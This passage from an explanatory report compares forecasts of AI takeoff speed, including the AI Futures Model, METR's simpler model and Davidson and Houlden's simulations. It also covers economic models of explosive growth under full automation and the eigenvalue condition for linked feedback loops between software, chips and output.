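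The initial speed-up therefore deserves as much scrutiny as r, and the evidence for it is thin. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply software progress would be about 10 times as fast when they were asked for the total speed-up, and 28 times as fast when they were asked about each source of gains separately. A calculation with elasticities gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

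They also simulated a gradual approach, in which AI speeds up software progress by 10% at first and contributes more over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. They suggest it rose because they also changed two other inputs. The gradual version starts further from the ceiling and with r at 1.7, since fewer of the easy improvements have been made.

### Coding speed and research taste

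The AI Futures Project instead follows AI through a series of milestones. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, together with a takeoff forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI. They then estimated a progress multiplier at each milestone, meaning how many times faster research would go with AI's help.

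If people would need ten years to cross a gap, and the multiplier rises from 5 to 50 by the same proportion with each tenth of the work, the crossing takes about nine months. The forecast's multipliers were about 5 for a superhuman coder (an AI that matches the best human programmers but is faster and more numerous) and 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. Its median path took eight months from the superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more months to superintelligence in every field. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, that is ten years of progress in 13 months. Only about a fifth of their simulations are faster.

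In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which covers both the approach to full automation and what follows. It has three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** AI can replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** AI also matches the best human researcher's taste, so people are no longer needed in AI research.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** At virtually every cognitive task, AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

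Research taste means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In each step of the model, effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its research taste is. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments the company can run. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste. Jones's equation gives the resulting improvement in software, which raises effective compute.

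In this model, faster coding has limited value. A hundred times as much coding labour is worth only about as much as coders who work ten times as fast, and they still have to share limited compute for experiments. The forecasters are very unsure how severe that limit is, and their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold. Better taste in choosing experiments helps researchers get past the limit because they learn more from the same compute.

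The fastest takeoffs therefore usually need taste to improve quickly enough to keep accelerating progress by itself. The model's test is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

where b is how long each doubling of AI's speed-up takes compared with the previous one, and m is how many times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With the median values, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the 2025 forecast b was about 0.7. The new model has b below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The change comes mainly from a slower estimate of how fast taste improves, which AI Futures Project based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on a variety of measures.

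With Lifland's parameters, 26% of simulations go from Automated Coder to ASI in less than a year and 43% in less than three years. In his own forecast, Lifland raises these odds to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, and partly because companies with plenty of AI labour could turn to research that needs less compute.

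Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, questioned whether so much detail was necessary. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while the version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight and doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. Its equation is

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. People concentrate on the other tasks, so when AI does 99% of the work, human labour goes 100 times as far. This does not make research 100 times as fast. The elasticity α is between roughly 0.1 and 0.35, and at 0.2 a hundredfold rise in effective labour makes software progress only 2.5 times as fast. The share f follows an S-shaped curve that rises with effective compute and never quite reaches 100%.

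Even with these cautious assumptions, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its initial level. Much of that increase comes from growing compute, which the model takes as given. Kwa's result makes extreme progress look less dependent on superhuman taste, but the model covers only the approach to full automation. If superhuman taste made research much more efficient, progress after full automation could be faster than the model implies.

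### Why the estimates run from one year to ten

The table compares the forecasts. The medians for the AI Futures Model and METR's model are approximate, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation has no fixed end point.

| Forecast | Start | End | Median duration and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric model (2023) | AI can do 20% of jobs, by value | AI can do all jobs | About 3 years |
| GATE (2025) | The economy of 2025 | AGI | About 9 years |
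| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Full automation of AI research | None | 57% chance of at least 3 years of progress in one year, 18% chance of at least 10 |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast (2025) | Superhuman coder | ASI | 13 months |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025, Lifland's parameters) | Automated Coder | ASI | 5 years; 26% under one year, 43% under three |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | AI does 25–50% of AI research | AI does 99% | 6.5 years; most runs finish by the mid-2030s |

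Some of the differences come only from the choice of start and end points. GATE and METR's model both include years in which people still do much of the work, whereas the AI 2027 forecast starts when AI has already overtaken people at coding. The times in different rows are therefore not directly comparable.

The two forecasts from the AI Futures Project cover nearly the same range of AI progress but differ mainly in the strength of the feedback. If the first doubling of AI's speed-up takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months when b is 0.7 and six and a half years when b is 1.2. Growing compute reduces this difference. The 2025 forecast held compute fixed, so nothing else could drive an explosion that lost momentum. In the newer model, compute keeps growing and can push a stalled takeoff to completion. As a result, both very fast and very slow takeoffs are less likely than in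 the old forecast, though 38% of simulations are still at least as fast as the old forecast's median.

Assumptions about partial automation have an even larger effect on the starting date. When AI Futures Project changed models, its central date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes about two of these five years to assuming that AI helps less with research before that date. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. It also made AI's contribution rise too quickly in the intervening years, partly because of a bug. Including compute for experiments, expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and updating other parameters each delayed the date by roughly another year.

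### Guesses, curves and revisions

The forecasters acknowledge that many of their inputs are guesses. AI Futures Project describes only some of its parameter values as grounded in data, and argues that a model at least makes the guesses explicit, so that others can change them. Davidson and Houlden's value of r also relies heavily on judgement. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to 4 to account for better capabilities and later stages of training, then lower it to 1.2, mainly because compute is fixed and ideas get harder to find. They give a reason for each adjustment, but each is much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

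The distance to the software ceiling is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI able to automate research will need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They add guesses about how far learning could improve beyond the brain's. When a reader objected that their range was too narrow, Davidson replied that the uncertainty was indeed far larger than in the simulation, and that a wider range would give more weight to really dramatic explosions.

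The first AI Futures Model predicted the date of the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon, and the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa found that a single parameter, which controls whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, switching to exponential growth delayed it by five years, to 2034. When the forecasters published the model, they defended faster-than-exponential growth because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. The horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a good argument that growth must become faster than exponential at some point, but it doesn't show when.

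In 2026 AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on the time horizon and adopted coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, as its preferred measure. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, as employee surveys at Anthropic suggest, it would take 15 months.

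A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three give similar dates. Kokotajlo considers the agreement a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for every method. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

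None of the three methods measures how fast progress would go after coding is automated. That speed depends more on taste. The newest evidence on taste is an evaluation by a small organisation, P-Zero Research, which was unpublished when the forecasters used it. It led Lifland to raise his estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves (from 2.1 to 2.3) and of the ratio of a top researcher's taste to a median researcher's (from 3.7 to 4). Kokotajlo was already using 3 and 4 for these numbers. If m is proportional to the first number and to the logarithm of the second, and nothing else changes from Lifland's December parameters, Lifland's revision lowers b from 1.2 to about 1.07, and Kokotajlo's values lower it to about 0.9. The two forecasters would then disagree about whether better taste alone can keep AI research accelerating.

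Kwa suspects that coding and research taste are not separate skills, because early research taste is much like the planning that programming requires. If so, AI that can take over long coding projects may already have much of the judgement needed for research, and the stage between automated coding and automated research could be short.

The same 2026 update began to account for the time needed to train each new leading model. This makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One forecaster also gives a 25% chance to unknown delays that would make any takeoff last at least six months. All of the group's forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

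The AI Futures Project pushed back its expected start of takeoff in 2025, then brought it forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In that update, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group later estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. This comparison tests the scenario's account of progress towards automated coding, but the takeoff that follows remains untested.

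A reader's comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was less than two and a half years away. Lifland replied that the gap in years had stayed about the same, which he found somewhat concerning. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that he expected little evidence about takeoff speeds within a year, and that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values.

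## Growth of the whole economy when machines replace labour

An AI laboratory can automate its own research long before most firms change how they work, so a forecast of AI capability isn't enough to forecast economic output. To connect the two, economists ask how growth would change if machines could do the jobs people do now.

### Why scarce labour keeps growth slow

Capital is everything people have built to help with production, such as factories, roads and computers. Each year people save part of the economy's output and add it to the capital stock, while part of the old stock wears out:

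yearly change in K = s × Y − d × K

Capital, K, grows by s × Y − d × K, where Y is output, s is the share of output saved and d is the share of capital that wears out. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, s × Y/K − d.

With a fixed number of workers, growth from adding capital fades. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops, which make people more productive at first, until nobody is left to use the next one. If capital earns a third of income, a standard production function implies that doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26%. Each unit of capital then produces 37% less than before, so the same saving rate adds proportionally less to the stock. Eventually, new investment only replaces capital that wears out.

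Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). Investment can't speed up growth for long, because it adds machines but not people.

### When capital can do all the work

Suppose machines could do every job, including building more machines. Twice as many machines would then produce twice as much output without any extra workers. If v is the yearly output of each unit of capital, Y = v × K, and the whole economy grows at the same rate as capital:

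growth rate = s × v − d

The United States had a GDP of about $29 trillion in 2024. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put its capital stock at $70 trillion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, so each dollar of capital goes with about $0.41 of output a year. If that ratio held under full automation, with an illustrative saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, the economy would grow by 0.2 × 0.41 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year, which is roughly its current rate. The table repeats the calculation for more productive capital and a higher saving rate.

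| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth with 20% saved | Growth with 40% saved |
|---|---|---|
| $0.41 (United States, 2024) | 3.3% | 12% |
| $1 | 15% | 35% |
| $2 | 35% | 75% |

These are continuous rates, so the threshold for explosive growth, 30% over a year, corresponds to a rate of 26%. If 20% of output is saved, the economy crosses that threshold when a dollar of capital produces about $1.56 a year, nearly four times today's figure.

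Today's ratio is only a rough guide to v, because 165 million people work with America's capital. Replacing them would require computers and robots, and v depends on what those cost. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the chips and electricity for one AI worker cost about $15,000 if an AI system needs as much computation as a human brain, which they take as 10^15 operations per second. At that cost, the economy in their model grows by more than 30% a year if people save about a fifth of output. If the brain's computation is ten times higher, which is also within the range of published estimates, they consider explosive growth unlikely at current chip prices.

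The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body, and Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot for work such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one at that price, people would have to save 83% of output, according to their formula. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the cost of physical work could still affect the growth rate more than the cost of cognitive work.

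Growth accelerates if v keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. People might save less as returns rise, but under the usual assumptions about how they weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

A resource in fixed supply, such as land, can keep growth from accelerating indefinitely. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, growth settles at a rate equal to the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year and land earns 5% of income, growth eventually reaches 20% a year. Without automation, and with capital earning a third of income, the same progress would produce growth of 1.5% a year.

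Growth can take a long time to reach its final rate. If a dollar of capital initially produced $0.41, with the saving and depreciation rates used above, capital would at first grow by only 3.3% a year, and growth would take about 90 years to reach 10%. The formula for the final rate is correct, but it would greatly overstate growth in the first decades after full automation.

Machines might also take over the production of machines while services still need people. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which the number of workers is fixed and consumption has an elasticity of α with respect to capital, so consumption grows α times as fast as capital. If α is a third and the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10%.

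### Hanson's model and the price of computers

In the best-known numerical example, from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), growth jumps about tenfold. The paper starts from a standard growth model and adds computers, which can either help human workers or replace them. Machine intelligence is possible from the beginning in the model, but firms start buying it only when computers become cheap enough to compete with wages.

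Steady growth in the model is

growth = (a + h × n + m × p) / (1 − k − m)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology and n is population growth, while p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The other letters are the weights in production of human labour (h), computers (m) and other capital (k). Hanson set a at 1%, n at 1.5% and k at 0.5, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 34.7%. Before machine intelligence, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02:

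(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Afterwards computers take over labour's weight, so h falls to zero and m rises to 0.27:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Once machines replace labour, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Erdil and Besiroglu give the growth rate after the change as about 40%. Falling computer prices account for nine tenths of the headline growth rate in the second calculation. Cheaper computers improve 2% of production before the change and 27% afterwards, and the extra output pays for more capital.

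The next table applies Hanson's formula to other rates of price decline. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips that do many calculations in parallel, including those used for AI, have kept improving for longer. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years.

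| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Hanson) | 4.3% | 45% |
| 2.5 years | 4.0% | 37% |
| 8.3 years (a fall of 8% a year) | 3.2% | 14% |
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% |

If computer prices stopped falling, machine intelligence would raise growth by only about half, to the rate that Hanson started with.

Hanson called his assumptions conservative, and some are, since technology in the main model doesn't improve any faster when machines do the research. Other assumptions speed up growth, such as that new capital is ready at once and never wears out, and that all machine labour gets cheaper at the same rate as computers, although a robot also contains motors, metal and batteries. Hanson also tested a case where customers insist on people for some services. When human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens from 18 to 27 months.

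He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, cutting the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model had no steady growth rate. Nobody can measure that weight to three decimal places, so the result is of little use for estimating a growth rate.

### How likely explosive growth is

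Davidson's 2021 report estimated a more than 10% chance that world output would grow by over 30% in some year before 2100. He got this figure by multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. He was unsure how fast an economy could grow before something held it back, but thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck would prevent growth of 30%.

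Doubt about whether the AI would arrive lowered Davidson's final probability about as much as doubt about its effect. Someone who now considers such AI almost certain this century, but keeps Davidson's estimate of its effect, would put the probability at more than a third.

Davidson compared his view with a survey in which every expert was 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey is weaker evidence against his view than it looks, because it showed respondents twentieth-century growth rates but didn't mention AI or include questions about extreme outcomes.

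Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They found that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace people at most or all tasks. They also examined nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources, slow automation and a preference for goods made by people, and judged the main ones unlikely to prevent explosive growth on their own. The chance that at least one of several moderately unlikely obstacles applies can still be large. It is smaller than it would be if the obstacles were independent, because some depend on the same unknown, which is how easily other inputs can replace whatever stays scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu advise against high confidence in their estimate because it applies the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

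Trammell and Korinek's survey of the theory, which gives no probabilities, mainly finds that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, because machines could then multiply. Automating research alone has a less certain effect. If the returns to research are about a third, as Bloom and his colleagues estimated for the whole American economy, long-run growth in technology would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growing by 1% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, after an initial burst while investment in research rises rapidly. Automated research could matter much more by bringing forward the date when machines can do everything else.

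### Wages and compute after full automation

Wages help to show which input limits growth. While people do work that machines can't, labour is scarce and wages rise with output. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computation they require. Machines can do more demanding tasks over time, and the outcome depends on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. If it does, machines eventually do every task.

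Labour can stop being scarce before then. Suppose the economy has nine units of machine capital for each unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work. Once machines can do more than 90% of the tasks, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they are capable of, so some people do those tasks too and earn no more than a machine would. If automation pauses and the number of machines grows, wages can recover.

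Korinek and Suh simulated an economy that reaches full automation after 20 years and one that reaches it after five. Growth was about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, especially in the five-year version, and wages collapsed as full automation approached. When they added a fixed resource such as minerals, output eventually stagnated. Trammell and Korinek also expect wages to rise at first, but they argue that whether wages later collapse depends on how automation unfolds and on features of technology that economists can't observe directly.

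The economist Pascual Restrepo makes compute the input that limits growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do any work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Machines eventually do all of the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output approaches

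Y = B × (Q + the compute needed to replicate all human work)

where Q is the total amount of compute and B is the output from each unit of it. The second term stays fixed while Q grows, so output ends up growing at the same rate as compute. Wages remain positive but can't exceed the cost of the compute that would do the same job. If an AI system could do an accountant's work on computers that cost $20,000 a year to run, no employer would pay an accountant more than that.

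If AI also does the research, output grows faster than compute, but growth does not explode. The growth rate of output is (1 + 1/β) times that of compute, where β is the depletion parameter for the whole economy. With a β of about 3, which matches Bloom's estimate if researchers never duplicate each other's work, output would grow a third faster than compute.

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, which is the model's main weakness as a guide to how fast output could grow. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, the model would imply that output eventually more than triples every year. But spending on information-processing equipment is a little under 2% of American GDP, and if it grew at that pace it would exceed all of GDP in less than four years. Compute therefore can't outgrow the economy for long unless it keeps getting cheaper.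 Once people have to pay for new computers out of current output, the growth rate again depends on the saving rate and on how much each dollar of equipment produces.

Thompson and colleagues also want models to explain where the compute comes from. They add that materials such as rare earths could limit growth even if AI replaced all labour, and that people may remain cheaper than AI for many tasks long after AI can do them. One study they cite found that even if the cost of automation halved every year, employers would still use people for decades on some visual tasks that AI could already do.

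Another of their examples is now out of date. They cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, as a sign that some abilities might need enormously more compute. At the time, the best AI system scored 16% and the average person 62%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organisers, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The concerns about materials and chip prices don't depend on this example.

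### The case for small effects

The most cited low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the savings on that work:

- AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
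- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by about 27%, and labour makes up a little over half of their total cost.

Acemoglu took the 27% from early experiments with AI assistants in writing and customer service, and the 23% from research on computer vision rather than language models. His estimate was reasonable given the evidence in early 2024, but it describes what the AI of that time would do over a decade.

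Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method in *AI and Growth* (2024) but read the evidence differently, and estimated a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Their median estimate, 0.68, is roughly ten times Acemoglu's yearly figure. Trammell and Korinek point out that both studies are mainly about production and include little on AI's effect on research.

The method also can't represent full automation. If firms used AI for every task and still saved 27% of labour costs, the calculation would give a one-time gain of about 14%. It leaves out the possibility that machines build more machines, which drives growth in the capital-only model. Acemoglu's estimate and Hanson's 45% are compatible because they concern different technologies.

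Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a newer argument for slow effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to progress rapidly and call it transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will be set by people and organisations, who have to change how they work before they can benefit. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended tasks, and most jobs contain plenty of open-ended tasks.

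This argument is strong while AI works inside existing firms. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise itself every time a new model comes out. The argument weakens as machines take over the reorganising too, or as new firms that rely on AI from the start displace older ones. Even then, courts, regulators and voters would move at a human pace. The argument is a good reason to expect output to lag behind capability by years, though it doesn't give a maximum growth rate.

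### Robots, factories and energy

For the whole economy to grow by 30% a year, the stock of machines and buildings has to double about every 2.6 years. China is the best precedent for fast growth in a large economy. Its output grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, doubling every seven and a half years. The country grew largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

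Some equipment has grown much faster. According to figures that Trammell and Korinek cite, the computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. But chips are a small part of the economy, so their makers could draw workers, buildings and electricity from the rest of it. An economy that doubles as a whole has no other sectors to draw them from.

Robots can sustain fast growth only if they can build robots. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots do the same work as people, but making robots also takes labour. If only people can supply that labour, output rises to a higher level and then stops growing. If one robot, with enough equipment, can produce more than one new robot, growth continues at a rate proportional to saving. This condition does not specify how quickly each robot builds the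 next.

Construction time matters here in the same way that generation time does for AI research. Suppose investment starts to produce output only after T years. In the capital-only model, the growth rate g then has to satisfy

g = s × v × e^(−g × T) − d

because today's new factories come from the smaller economy of T years ago. The table solves this equation for two economies with depreciation of 5%. The first invests an amount equal to 35% of its capital stock each year. The second has machines that are ten times as productive, so it invests 350%.

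| Construction time | Growth, ordinary machines | Growth, machines ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 345% |
| 1 year | 23% | 111% |
| 2 years | 19% | 74% |
| 5 years | 13% | 41% |

Delays reduce growth most where it would otherwise be fastest. Machines that are ten times as productive raise growth more than elevenfold with no delay, but only threefold with a five-year delay. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly, but in the model used here a two-year delay reduces it by more than a third. AI could also shorten construction times, though it would still take time for concrete to harden and to secure access to land for power lines.

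Regulation can have the same effect as slow construction. If permits add three years to a project that takes two, growth in the table falls from 19% to 13%, or from 74% to 41%. Governments could also restrict large training runs, or require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals, which would leave weak links in the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold back growth this way for decades, because a country that allowed AI would gain enormous wealth and military power. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers got both out of the country, and England had given up the bans by the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but it is less relevant to ordinary planning rules, which could slow construction in every country even if no government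 meant to slow AI.

Energy and land would limit growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, while Trammell and Korinek estimate more than five thousand times. If energy use had to grow as fast as output, at 30% a year, it would reach the lower estimate in 26 years and the higher one in about 32. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for some 16 years of such growth if buildings spread in proportion to output. Using energy or land more efficiently would extend these times. These limits would end explosive growth within a few decades, but they don't prevent it from starting.

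Slow automation could prevent explosive growth, usually defined as growth of about 30% a year. Suppose that replacing human labour eventually makes the world economy 100 times as large. Output would grow by an average of 29% a year if this took 18 years, 12% if it took 40 years and 6% if it took 80. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible passage from AI's first noticeable economic effects to full automation. They also expect most of the growth to come near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Growth could therefore exceed 30% for several years even if it averaged 12% over 40 years.

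## Feedback between AI research, hardware and the wider economy

The models of the software loop hold compute fixed, and many models of the whole economy take AI's progress as given. But AI progress, compute and economic output affect one another. Better AI can help engineers design better chips, and if it also raises output, people can afford more of them.

### Three loops at different speeds

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, and a laboratory can use the improved system for research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out.

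In the chip-design loop, AI helps design chips that do more calculations per dollar. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges a chip's components, has reportedly contributed to every new generation of Google's own AI chips since 2020. But a better design has no effect on AI research until the chips are made and installed in a data centre.

The third loop runs through chip production and the rest of industry. AI raises output, part of that pays for more chips, factories and power plants, and the extra compute makes AI more capable. Chan and colleagues say hardware depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

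This third loop can start inside a single company. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" in their equations can mean either GDP or one AI firm's revenue. A firm that earns more can buy more chips without noticeably raising chip prices, and this is already happening. The loop can therefore speed up AI progress before it has much effect on GDP.

### The eigenvalue condition

The economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when a set of linked loops produces explosive growth, by which they mean growth that reaches a finite-time singularity. The latest version of their model is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

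A simple case has two sectors, software (S) and chip quality (H), each of which helps the other. With illustrative exponents, the equations are

dS/dt = a × S^0.5 × H^0.6

dH/dt = b × S^0.6 × H^0.5

where a and b are constants. The exponents are elasticities, and together they form a matrix:

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software | +0.5% | +0.6% |
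| Yearly gain in chip quality | +0.6% | +0.5% |

If chips never improve, 1% better software raises the yearly gain in software by only 0.5%, so the gain shrinks relative to the total and growth slows. Chip growth slows in the same way if software never improves. But if both improve by 1%, each yearly gain rises by 1.1% (0.5% + 0.6%). The gains then grow faster than the totals, so growth accelerates.

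The figure of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular mix of increases without changing its proportions. Here the mix is equal parts software and chips, but other exponents could make it uneven. Growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. For a single automated loop, this is the condition r > 1.

An easier test for two sectors that would each slow down alone is to compare two products. Growth is explosive if the product of the cross-effects is larger than the product of the amounts by which each sector's own elasticity falls short of 1. Here the first product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so growth is explosive. If the cross-effects were 0.4, their product would be 0.16 and the largest eigenvalue 0.9, so progress would slow down even though each sector still helped the other.

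The next table follows software in this example when both sectors start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year.

| Year | Software if chips never improve | Its growth rate | Software if both improve | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 25 | 5 | 4.4% | 18 | 13% |
| 50 | 12 | 2.9% | 1,024 | 20% |
| 75 | 23 | 2.1% | 1 million | 40% |
| 100 | 36 | 1.7% | no value | no value |

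With fixed chips, each doubling of software takes 41% longer than the one before. When both improve, each doubling takes 7% less time.

### Why the condition gives no date

The explosive path in the table takes 50 years to double its growth rate and a century to reach the singularity. Elasticities are ratios of percentages and contain no unit of time, so the eigenvalue cannot show how long anything takes. The time comes from the constants a and b, which set the initial growth rates. Three versions of the example have the same eigenvalue of 1.1 but very different dates:

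| Initial growth of software | Initial growth of chip quality | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 10% a year | 100 years |
| 100% a year | 10% a year | 31 years |
| 100% a year | 100% a year | 10 years |

In the middle case, software growth would fall from 100% a year to about 44% after six years, then start to rise. It would fall at first because the easy software improvements run out quickly while chips are still improving slowly. Someone who measured only software progress over those six years would probably conclude that the feedback loop was dying out.

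In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an August 2026 column, Davidson and colleagues say that output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback is only slightly above the threshold.

### How automation strengthens the economic loop

The same test shows why economic growth is not explosive today. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), an early presentation of the model, has two sectors, ideas and capital. Ideas get much harder to find as they accumulate, and capital has an elasticity of only 0.4 in production and 0.1 in research. With these values, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.44.

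Automation raises both of capital's elasticities, because higher output pays for more machines to do the automated tasks.

The full model has four sectors: software research, research on chip quality, all other research, and the production of goods and services. AI does some share of the tasks in each. The amount of AI labour is software quality multiplied by the number of chips and by the quality of each chip, so progress in software or chips helps every sector that uses AI. Part of the output pays for new chips and other capital. Growth is explosive if

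f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_Y + f_A × r_A / α > 1

where f is the share of tasks that AI does in software research (S), chip research (H), production (Y) and all other research (A). Each r is the returns to research effort in that field, and α is labour's share of income. This inequality is the eigenvalue condition written out for the four sectors.

In a January 2026 draft, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues set r at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for other research, with α at 0.6. The software value is a round figure based on estimates of 0.83 for computer chess and up to 1.3 for other programs. The other two come from Bloom and his colleagues. The condition becomes

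f_S + 5 × f_H + f_Y + 0.53 × f_A > 1

so automating 1% of chip research contributes as much as automating 5% of production.

### How much automation the condition requires

The table gives the draft's thresholds, assuming AI does the same share of tasks in each listed sector and none in the others. The draft gives no figure for doubled growth when AI does only research on software or chips.

| Sectors in which AI does some tasks | Share that doubles long-run growth | Share that makes growth explosive |
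|---|---|---|
| Software research | not given | about 100% |
| Chip research | not given | 20% |
| Software and chip research | not given | 17% |
| Software research and production | 16% | 50% |
| Chip research and production | 12% | 17% |
| Software research, chip research and production | 11% | 14% |
| All four | 8% | 13% |
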